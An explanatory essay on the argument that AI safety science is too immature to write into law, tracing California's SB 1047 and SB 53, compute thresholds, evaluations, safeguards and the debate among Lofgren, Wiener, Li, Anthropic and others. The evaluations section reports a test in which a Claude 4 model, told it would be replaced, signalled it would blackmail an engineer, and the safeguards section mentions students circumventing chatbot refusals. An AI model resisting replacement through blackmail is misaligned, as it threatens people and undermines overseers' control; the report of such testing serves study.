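# The argument that AI safety science is too immature to write into law

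## Background: frontier models, safety testing and two California bills

The argument that AI safety science is too immature to write into law is an objection to legally requiring developers to make their AI models safe. Its proponents hold that nobody yet knows how to test advanced models for danger, or how to secure them, well enough for a statute to demand it, so developers could not meet such a requirement. They may still accept that these models could do great harm. In 2024 a number of AI researchers and members of Congress pressed this objection against SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents.

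### Frontier models and the computing threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train general-purpose models, which engineers call foundation models, on a very broad body of data. The models can then do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a program or operating a web browser, whereas the software that recommends films on Netflix has a single job. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The frontier changes fast, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

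Both California bills identify frontier models by the total computation used to train them, because a law that applied simply to "the most capable models" would leave developers unsure whether it covered them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and both bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

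Both bills use training computation to identify frontier models. Progress in AI has come largely from scaling, meaning the use of ever more resources in training, so the models trained with the most computation also tend to be the most capable. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, whereas they cannot know what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 text of that bill covered models above 10^26 operations, as well as any model that developers could expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability. The final text replaced the benchmark clause with a requirement that the training computation also cost more than $100 million. Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), gave the falling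 price of computing as the reason for the cost requirement, since a threshold in operations alone would in time have covered much smaller companies. SB 53 defines a frontier model by computation alone, but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that computation and cost can be poor proxies for the risk a system poses to society, but defends such thresholds as possibly the only workable marker until government agencies can carry out good evaluations of their own. The revenue test also has critics. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto advised against thresholds based on company size, because small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, and it named DeepSeek as the example. Industry associations quoted that advice when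 they asked the legislature to change SB 53. From 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the definitions need updating. The legislature had no direct test of dangerousness and used the threshold in its place, so the threshold already reflects the limits of the science.

### Evaluations, safeguards and safety frameworks

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and developers and others use it to judge whether the model is dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a simple example to legislators. Students in an MIT classroom were asked to find out whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidates, explained how to make them, and identified DNA suppliers that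 might not screen orders. The exercise was not a controlled study and did not establish that anyone in the room could have produced a virus. More formal evaluations fix the tasks and scoring in advance, and the better ones also compare the results with, for instance, what a person could find through a search engine. Policy writers call the difference the model's marginal risk.

Other evaluations test for tendencies, which requires the tester to arrange a situation in which the tendency could appear. Before Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, its researchers told one of them that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model signalled that it would blackmail the engineer. Inferring from such a result how a model would behave outside the test is much harder than checking whether it can answer a question on virology.

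A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure meant to reduce the chance or size of harm from a model. The most familiar example is training a chatbot to refuse when a user asks for help with a weapon. The chatbots in the MIT exercise had safeguards, and the students got around them within the hour. Some safeguards lie outside the model, such as the security around its weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train the refusals away. How dangerous the bare model is and how dangerous it is with its safeguards working are therefore separate questions. SB 1047 would have made developers consider both questions, since the testing procedure it required had to take account of safeguards and of what people might do to the model after training.

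A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Typically, the developer names in advance a capability that would be alarming, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and chooses evaluations to detect it. It then commits to putting particular safeguards in place before it releases a model with that capability or uses one widely inside the company. The weakness of this design is that the safeguards never take effect if no evaluation can detect the capability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in its letter supporting SB 53 it told legislators that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Companies wrote these documents voluntarily and could rewrite them at will. Both California bills sought to make them compulsory, SB 1047 under the name "safety and security protocol"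 and SB 53 under the name "frontier AI framework".

### The two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. He published an outline of the first in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation. The spring version was the most demanding. It required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". Those who could had to certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Those who could not were still allowed to go ahead if they followed a list of precautions. Amendments in June and August 2024 removed the perjury clause, replaced the planned office with a smaller board, and changed the developer's central duty to reasonable care, the ordinary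 standard in negligence law. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

In its final form, SB 1047 applied to anyone who trained a model above the thresholds of computation and cost, or who spent more than $10 million on a large further round of training for an existing one. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, write and follow a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted version of that protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million in damage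 from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for much beyond training and testing. The bill also called for yearly independent audits from 2026, a report to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of a safety incident, and protection for employees who raised concerns. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

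Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Among other objections, he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a California approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". At the same time, he announced that he would work on an alternative with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, and other experts (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Li led with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

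Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the working group had published its report, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Artificial intelligence models*. Amendments continued into September, and by then the Assembly's privacy committee described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *California's SB 53*.

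The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sorts developers into two tiers. Everyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model, notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who warn the authorities. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the Office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Attorney General can seek up to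 $1 million per violation from the larger developers. The law does not specify which tests or limits a framework must contain, or set a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

### Substantive rules and process rules

That last difference is between what Casper and colleagues call substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. In their example from food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule, because the manufacturer may still sell what it likes if it tells the buyer what is inside.

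SB 1047 contained both substantive and process rules. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, and a court applying it would have had to decide whether a particular model was safe enough. Its requirements for a published protocol, audits and incident reports were process rules. SB 53 consists almost wholly of process rules, but it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a promise in that framework not to release a certain kind of model becomes enforceable. The state can then punish a release, but only for breaching a limit that the developer set for itself and may later revise, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

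Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, require more knowledge than process rules, such as a labelling requirement. A regulator should have good grounds for thinking an ingredient harmful at the doses people eat before banning it, but needs only a reliable way to measure what is in the packet to require a label. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information. The comparison with food makes AI measurement look somewhat more reliable than it is. Chemists know how to measure sugar and fat, whereas a published AI evaluation result covers only what the evaluation was able to detect. Process rules may therefore also depend on methods that do not yet work well, though less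 than bans do.

People opposed SB 1047 for many reasons. Some thought the risk of catastrophe was too small or too speculative to legislate about, and others wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Someone could reasonably hold either position even if the tests were perfect. The objection from immature science is narrower and concerns whether the methods for testing and securing frontier models are ready to support binding legal duties, and if so, which ones.

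## The argument step by step, and who made it

No opponent of SB 1047 set out the objection from immature science as a formal argument. Opponents made it in letters, articles and press statements in August and September 2024, usually mixed with complaints about start-ups, open-source software and the proper role of Congress. Put in order, and with one assumption that they mostly left unspoken, it runs as follows:

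1. A law can sensibly require a developer to reach a certain level of safety only if there is a way to show whether a model has reached it.
2. For frontier models, no such way exists.
3. A duty that nobody can show they have met does harm. Officials and courts enforce it arbitrarily, developers give up useful work to stay clear of it, or companies produce paperwork that satisfies it without making anyone safer.
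4. The legislature should therefore not enact such a duty yet.

This conclusion is much narrower than a case against regulating frontier AI. Because of the word "yet", it no longer applies once someone develops the missing methods. It also covers only duties to achieve a level of safety, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Developers can show that they comply with most process rules without knowing how safe their models are, so the argument gives no reason to oppose those rules.

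Zoe Lofgren, the member of Congress who pressed the objection hardest, made roughly this distinction. She was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which deals with AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, she described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy" and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Yet she supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research. On 19 August, after the Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Assembly's Speaker that they still opposed it, but they praised its new public reporting requirements (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, reported that an advocacy group asked the bill's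 opponents in Congress after the veto to take the lead on the provisions they had endorsed.

### Four claims about what was missing

Opponents of the bill did not distinguish between four claims about why a developer might be unable to show that its model is safe enough: that nobody has proved the hazard is real, that there is no valid test for identifying dangerous models, that no safeguard has been shown to work, and that experts have not agreed on standards. Each of these can be true without the others. A developer might have an excellent test for whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, but no dependable way to stop the model from doing so. Ten laboratories might each have a serviceable test but be unable to agree on which one to adopt.

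Lofgren questioned the hazard itself, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice and other trade groups went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Strictly, this is a different argument, since a law against an unreal hazard is unnecessary however good the tests are. It is also hard to reconcile with Lofgren's claim, in the preceding paragraph of her letter, that tests are missing. If nobody can test reliably for a dangerous capability, the lack of evidence that models have it is a poor reason to think that they do not.

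She could answer that she meant recorded harm, which does not depend on tests. But the record covered only the models of the day. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more computation than any then in existence, as Russell, Yu and colleagues, in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, pointed out. (Two of the letter's signatories, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, went on to write *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with David Krueger.)

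Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made a more careful version of the claim about the hazard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. The seventeen authors included Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had asked Newsom to veto the bill. They held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks it addresses should meet a "high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. They mentioned SB 1047 only as an example of a debate in which researchers could not agree on the evidence, and did not say whether the bill met their standard.

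Bommasani and colleagues favoured transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested a registry of capable ones, and called for adverse event reporting, which documents how people have misused AI and with what consequences. Presumably they did not think these measures had to wait for a high standard of proof. They also wanted developers to evaluate models before release, and to have people deliberately attack the models to find weaknesses (red teaming), as part of an early warning system. This leaves room for the view that a test can be reliable enough to raise an alarm but too unreliable to justify a legal ban.

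The claim that valid tests did not exist was more central to the opposition in Congress. Lofgren wrote that developers lacked the standardised evaluations they would need to "confirm with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, joined by postdoctoral researchers and students at Stanford and the University of Southern California, objected more bluntly to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) quoted the passage with approval. Researchers at Caltech also wrote an open letter against the bill.

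Lofgren's wording covers only the easier half of the problem. A tester can confirm that a model could cause a critical harm with one convincing demonstration, but showing that it could not means ruling out every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of. Danielle Fong, the head of an energy company, raised this harder task when she signed a letter urging a veto, organised by Stoica, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Open Letter*), and commented that no one could simulate everything an AI system can do. She was surely right, but her point is a much stronger objection to a duty to prove a model harmless than to a duty to look for particular dangers. The spring version of SB 1047, which asked developers whether they could rule out a hazardous capability, came closer to requiring such proof than the final version did.

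Eight California Democrats in the House, led by Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August that methods for "understanding and mitigating" the risks of AI were in their infancy. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they added that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including their privacy. This second objection applies even to safeguards that work, since a developer could perhaps prevent more misuse by watching closely what its customers do, but would intrude on their privacy by doing so. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

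Industry groups used the same doubt to argue that compliance was impossible. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* described the bill's requirements as "technically infeasible". CalChamber objected that a developer would be liable even when someone else had jailbroken its model (found a way around its refusals). This objection is strongest when the developer has published the model's weights, because it then cannot control what others do with their copies.

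The fourth claim was about standards. Lofgren wrote that SB 1047 required firms to follow voluntary guidance that "does not yet exist", from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same point in almost the same words when it announced its opposition to the bill. Eric Auld, who worked at the AI company Together AI and signed Stoica's letter, wrote: "We don't yet know the appropriate safety standards for this technology." He thought the standards would probably differ between applications.

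Lofgren and Eshoo added that specialists disagreed about the scope, categories and definitions of AI safety. Their main example was a statistical analysis that, they said, had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" in language models. The example shows that researchers can mistake a feature of their measurements for a feature of the model, but a well-designed test of one specific ability, such as planning a cyberattack, would not necessarily fail in the same way.

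Missing standards support the argument less than missing tests do. A profession can agree on a bad test, and a developer can have a good one before anyone standardises it, so a missing standard does not show that safety is impossible to demonstrate. It is relevant to the charge of arbitrary enforcement, because without a standard a developer cannot tell in advance what evidence the Attorney General or a court will accept.

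### Li's article and the harm of a premature duty

Li (2024), the best-known scientist among the opponents, made her main attack on SB 1047 in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill...*, published by Fortune on 6 August. She argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, damage open-source software through a mandatory "kill switch", and cut academics off from models they needed for research. She also called the threshold of computation and cost arbitrary, and objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She made none of these four claims, and did not write that evaluations were missing or invalid. Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the other opponents in Congress sided with Li, which may be why readers take her article as testimony about the state of the science. Her signature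 on *A Path* seven weeks later is better evidence that she thought the science too limited.

Li's article supports a different step in the argument, the claim that imposing a legal duty too early does harm. She wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of its model, and that liability would make developers "pull back and act defensively". Lofgren predicted more specifically that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

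Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, described a different harm in his comment on Stoica and colleagues' letter. He wrote that companies would have to guess what a court would find reasonable, and that the safest choice would be to copy everyone else. The bill would therefore "freeze AI safety practices at their current state" and create a risk of liability for anyone who tried a new approach. This is a more serious version of the worry about paperwork. If existing methods are poor, a law that makes it safe to copy them will spread them and discourage the search for better ones.

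Unlike Li's prediction, Chilson's depends on the science being immature. Copying the common practice does little harm once that practice is good, but a developer with perfect tests might still hesitate to publish a model if it could later be sued over it.

### Wiener's reply and the supporting letters

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He disputed nearly every part of her case, including her claim about the hazard. He cited press reports that national security experts had found AI models fast approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models. Lofgren had asked for evidence of harm, but Wiener offered evidence of growing ability, so they were partly arguing about different things.

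His most important point addressed the assumption that a safety duty requires an accepted way to show that a developer has met it. SB 1047, he wrote, did not impose a "rigid set of requirements". Developers of the largest models had to test for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found it, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They did not need a licence or advance approval from the government. He argued that the bill's requirements could change with the field because it referred to NIST's standards and industry best practice instead of specifying particular tests.

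Russell and colleagues defended the amended bill on the same ground. They rejected the view that "science needs to be more developed prior to requiring any evaluations or safeguards". On their reading, the law would have examined how a developer behaved. A developer can document what it tested, what it found and what it did in response, even if it cannot say precisely how safe the model is.

This answers the fear that California would write the crude tests of 2024 into law and be stuck with them. It answers Lofgren's main complaint less well. Letting developers choose a method helps little if all the available methods are unreliable, and somebody, probably a judge in the end, would still have had to decide whether the developer had chosen sensibly and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

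Wiener also argued that developers already had guidance to work from. In July 2024 NIST had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the largest developers had promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to carry out safety evaluations. In the passage of the Seoul promises that Russell and colleagues quoted, the companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable and to assess whether their models had crossed them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which is close to the central prohibition in SB 1047. These promises count against the claim that a duty to make such assessments was impossible to meet, unless the companies had promised something they did not know how to do.

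Still, the companies' promises are poor evidence that they could keep them. They may have expected the methods to be developed in time, and they had kept the right to set the thresholds themselves. Misjudging a risk under a voluntary commitment could have damaged a company's reputation, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have sued. A company can reasonably accept a difficult aim as a voluntary goal and object to it as a legal obligation, although the public may then wonder what the voluntary goal was worth. Wiener concluded that people should not have to rely on commitments that nobody could enforce.

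Supporters of the bill predicted benefits rather than harm. Russell and colleagues expected liability to encourage research into evaluation and safeguards, because developers would want better ways to avoid causing a catastrophe and paying for it. Gandhi also expected the bill to push developers towards safer models, and said so in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Russell and colleagues noted that regulation had made food, medicines and buildings safer, and that their developers often have to test them before release. Those examples support a duty to test, but the letter did not show that liability had improved testing methods, and Chilson's comment named no industry in which liability had stopped them from improving. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends a good deal on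 whether courts accept common practice as a sufficient defence.

Wiener wrote that if lawmakers insisted on completely clear standards first, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". Gandhi made a similar point about "perfect information". Both overstated their opponents' demands. Lofgren asked for standardised evaluations and further study, which is much less than complete clarity. But she did not say what results would satisfy her. When she welcomed the veto in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said only that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Wiener's complaint was fair to the extent that people who ask to wait without saying what they are waiting for can make the same request every year.

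That criticism is less fair to Bommasani and colleagues, who proposed a way to end the wait. They wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matched possible developments, such as a model acquiring a specific capability or causing a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People could then agree on what to do if a development happened, even if they disagreed about how likely it was. The proposal included four milestones for producing the blueprint, beginning with a classification of risks, but no dates for reaching them.

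On the day that Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they granted that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but considered the risks probable and serious enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary. They thought that some could emerge within years. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed how much it left to developers, who would assess their own risks and would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. Like Lofgren, they particularly praised the whistleblower protections.

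Some of their reasoning is weaker than their credentials would suggest. They argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them, but a company may well mind paying for tests, audits and lawyers to deal with a danger that does not exist. They also observed, correctly, that industry and governments had made aircraft and medicines remarkably safe through deliberate effort. That is a good reason to make the same effort for AI, but it does not settle whether the legal duty should come before or after the methods for meeting it. Their letter is most useful as evidence that the bill's leading scientific supporters did not regard the science as settled but thought the law could require precautions anyway.

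### What the critics misread

Several complaints against SB 1047 rested on misreadings, most clearly those about the kill switch. Li warned that developers would hesitate to build on open models that somebody might delete, and Lofgren said that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener replied that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models in its own possession, so the requirement stopped applying to a model once the developer had released it for others to run.

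Li also gave the impression that a developer would be liable whenever anyone misused its model. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told her that this did not fit his understanding of the bill (Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*). According to Russell and colleagues, the amended text would have held a developer financially responsible only if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model exceeded the thresholds and caused or materially enabled a catastrophe of the specified size. The catastrophe also had to be one that a search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled just as well. Developers would not have had to foresee every possible use. However, Li was writing before the August amendments, when the bill still demanded reasonable assurance.

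Lofgren's statement about NIST was partly wrong. Gandhi pointed out that the bill would not have forced developers to follow the agency's guidance, and that NIST had published some in July. Wiener acknowledged that this guidance was only a draft. Draft guidance on good practice is also different from a standardised evaluation, so Gandhi's corrections do not affect what Lofgren said about tests.

The worry about open models also still partly applies. Gandhi said that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying an open model would become responsible for its safety. By implication, the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, so before publishing the weights it would have had to judge what strangers might do to the model within that budget. That is a hard question about safeguards, and nobody claimed in the supporting letters that anyone could answer it reliably.

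The bill's supporters did not name a validated test for catastrophic risk either, and Wiener accepted that the field was "still evolving". The two sides were closer on the state of the science than the tone of their letters suggests. They disagreed mainly about what the bill required a developer to show. Lofgren treated it as a duty to know with confidence what a model could do. If that was right, the lack of good tests was nearly a decisive objection to the bill. Wiener described a duty to test and then take reasonable steps, and a court could take the poor state of the tests into account when judging whether a developer had met it.

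## What reasonable assurance and reasonable care require of a developer

Lofgren's reading fits the early versions of SB 1047 better, and Wiener's fits the final one. The legislature rewrote the bill's central duty in stages between March and August 2024, and the final version concerned the developer's conduct more than the model's safety.

### From ruling out danger to taking care

Under the March text, a developer made a "positive safety determination" when it found, before training a model, that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the developer also had to rule out the model coming close to such a capability, leave a margin for safety, and count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model.

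That is a lot to claim about a model that does not yet exist. The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) allowed one way to do it by comparison. The new model had to be one that would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that had already qualified. A developer hoping to build the best model in the world could not have used this method.

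In April the legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer that did not claim the exemption had to write a safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm. But the protocol also had to identify tests and results good enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, so the bill still contained this harder requirement.

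Even so, the April text allowed for ignorance. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A claim was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A problem was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as NIST, had identified it by the time of release. This part of the duty therefore depended on what the field knew, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill presupposed finished methods.

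By June the bill used reasonable assurance for the exemption as well, and stated that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". CalChamber (2024), which had called the bill's requirements infeasible in April, now complained of a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to claim the exemption but decide on the exemption before training it. That overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it took the listed precautions. Nonetheless, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, agreed that the exemption made little sense and proposed abolishing it.

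The committee's amendments also changed what a developer had to be assured of. The earlier standard was that the model lacked a hazardous capability, and the new one was that it posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A model with dangerous knowledge of virology could meet the new standard if its safeguards were good enough. The duty therefore depended less on capability tests and more on evidence about safeguards.

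The committee doubted that developers could meet one part of the bill. The original developer remained responsible for a model until somebody else had retrained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. Much less retraining can change how a model behaves. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). It also cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee wrote of guaranteeing safety across such a range, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let a state office adjust the thresholds from 2027.

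The Assembly replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care in amendments that FastDemocracy dates to August 19. The change is clearest in the clause on testing. In June, a protocol had to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. In the final text, the California Legislature asked for a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed such a risk. If no sufficient test exists, a developer cannot comply with the June wording, but it can comply with the August wording by using the best tests available and taking their weaknesses seriously.

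The final text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. A court can examine all four without first establishing how dangerous the model is.

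One important provision, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, did not fit this pattern because it contained no reference to care. Read literally, it would have applied even to a developer that had tested conscientiously and reached the wrong conclusion. A court might have read it less strictly, because "unreasonable risk" is a term from negligence law, but the legislature did not ensure that. Lofgren's complaint about missing tests remained strongest against this provision. She and Eshoo acknowledged the "additional flexibility and clarity" of the August amendments but still saw substantial problems in the bill's underlying design.

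Brookings argued that opponents had misrepresented the earlier standard, reasonable assurance, by writing that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. The Caltech researchers called such confidence "virtually impossible", but the bill expressly said that it did not require certainty. The threat of perjury was also less serious than it sounded, because a conviction in California requires a person to willfully state something they know to be false, and an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. Brookings thought that the misreading had probably helped to get reasonable assurance removed, and that the change to reasonable care made the standard less rigorous on safety but more legally certain.

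The correction is fair, but it does not settle how much assurance was enough. A developer could be 90 or 99 percent confident and still have less than practical certainty. The bill did not specify a required confidence level or a procedure for choosing one.

### Reasonable assurance in auditing and nuclear licensing

"Reasonable assurance" works better as a standard where a profession has spent decades working out what it means. International auditing standards define it as a high but not absolute level of assurance that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Auditors reach it by collecting enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion acceptably low. They confirm balances with banks, attend stock counts and test samples of transactions, and accounting rules define what counts as a misstatement. They use "limited assurance" for the weaker conclusion that a less thorough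 review can support. Auditors still miss frauds, but when they do, an investigator can compare their work with detailed standards for what they should have done.

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant a plant an operating licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. Its staff can draw on the operating histories of many reactors, tests of materials, and models that estimate how component failures could combine to damage the core. A frontier developer in 2024 had nothing comparable for estimating the chance that its model would help someone build a weapon.

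However, nuclear regulators adopted the phrase long before they had all these methods. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission found reasonable assurance and granted a provisional permit to build the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit. Its advisory committee on reactor safety had reported that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*, largely because the company would need another, firmer safety finding before it could operate the plant. The first comprehensive attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents did not appear until 1975.

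Fermi is a doubtful example of the benefits of acting early, because part of its fuel melted in 1966, though without known harm to the public. But it shows that a legal standard of assurance can come before mature methods if an official can give provisional approval and demand better evidence later. Under SB 1047, which never had that arrangement, a developer would have assessed its own model, and the state would have decided whether it agreed only when it reviewed the assessment afterwards.

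### Anthropic's case for waiting until harm

The timing of enforcement mattered as much as the wording of the duty. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless the legislature changed how it would be enforced. The company objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt.

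Anthropic objected to pre-harm enforcement mainly because the science was immature. Such enforcement might suit an industry with known best practices, it wrote, but in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first of its kind and less than a year old. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the legislature and state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes and would therefore make companies do burdensome or useless things. It also doubted that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could set good standards. It asked for less strict rules on reproducible testing, since rigid ones might lock the industry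 into poor practices.

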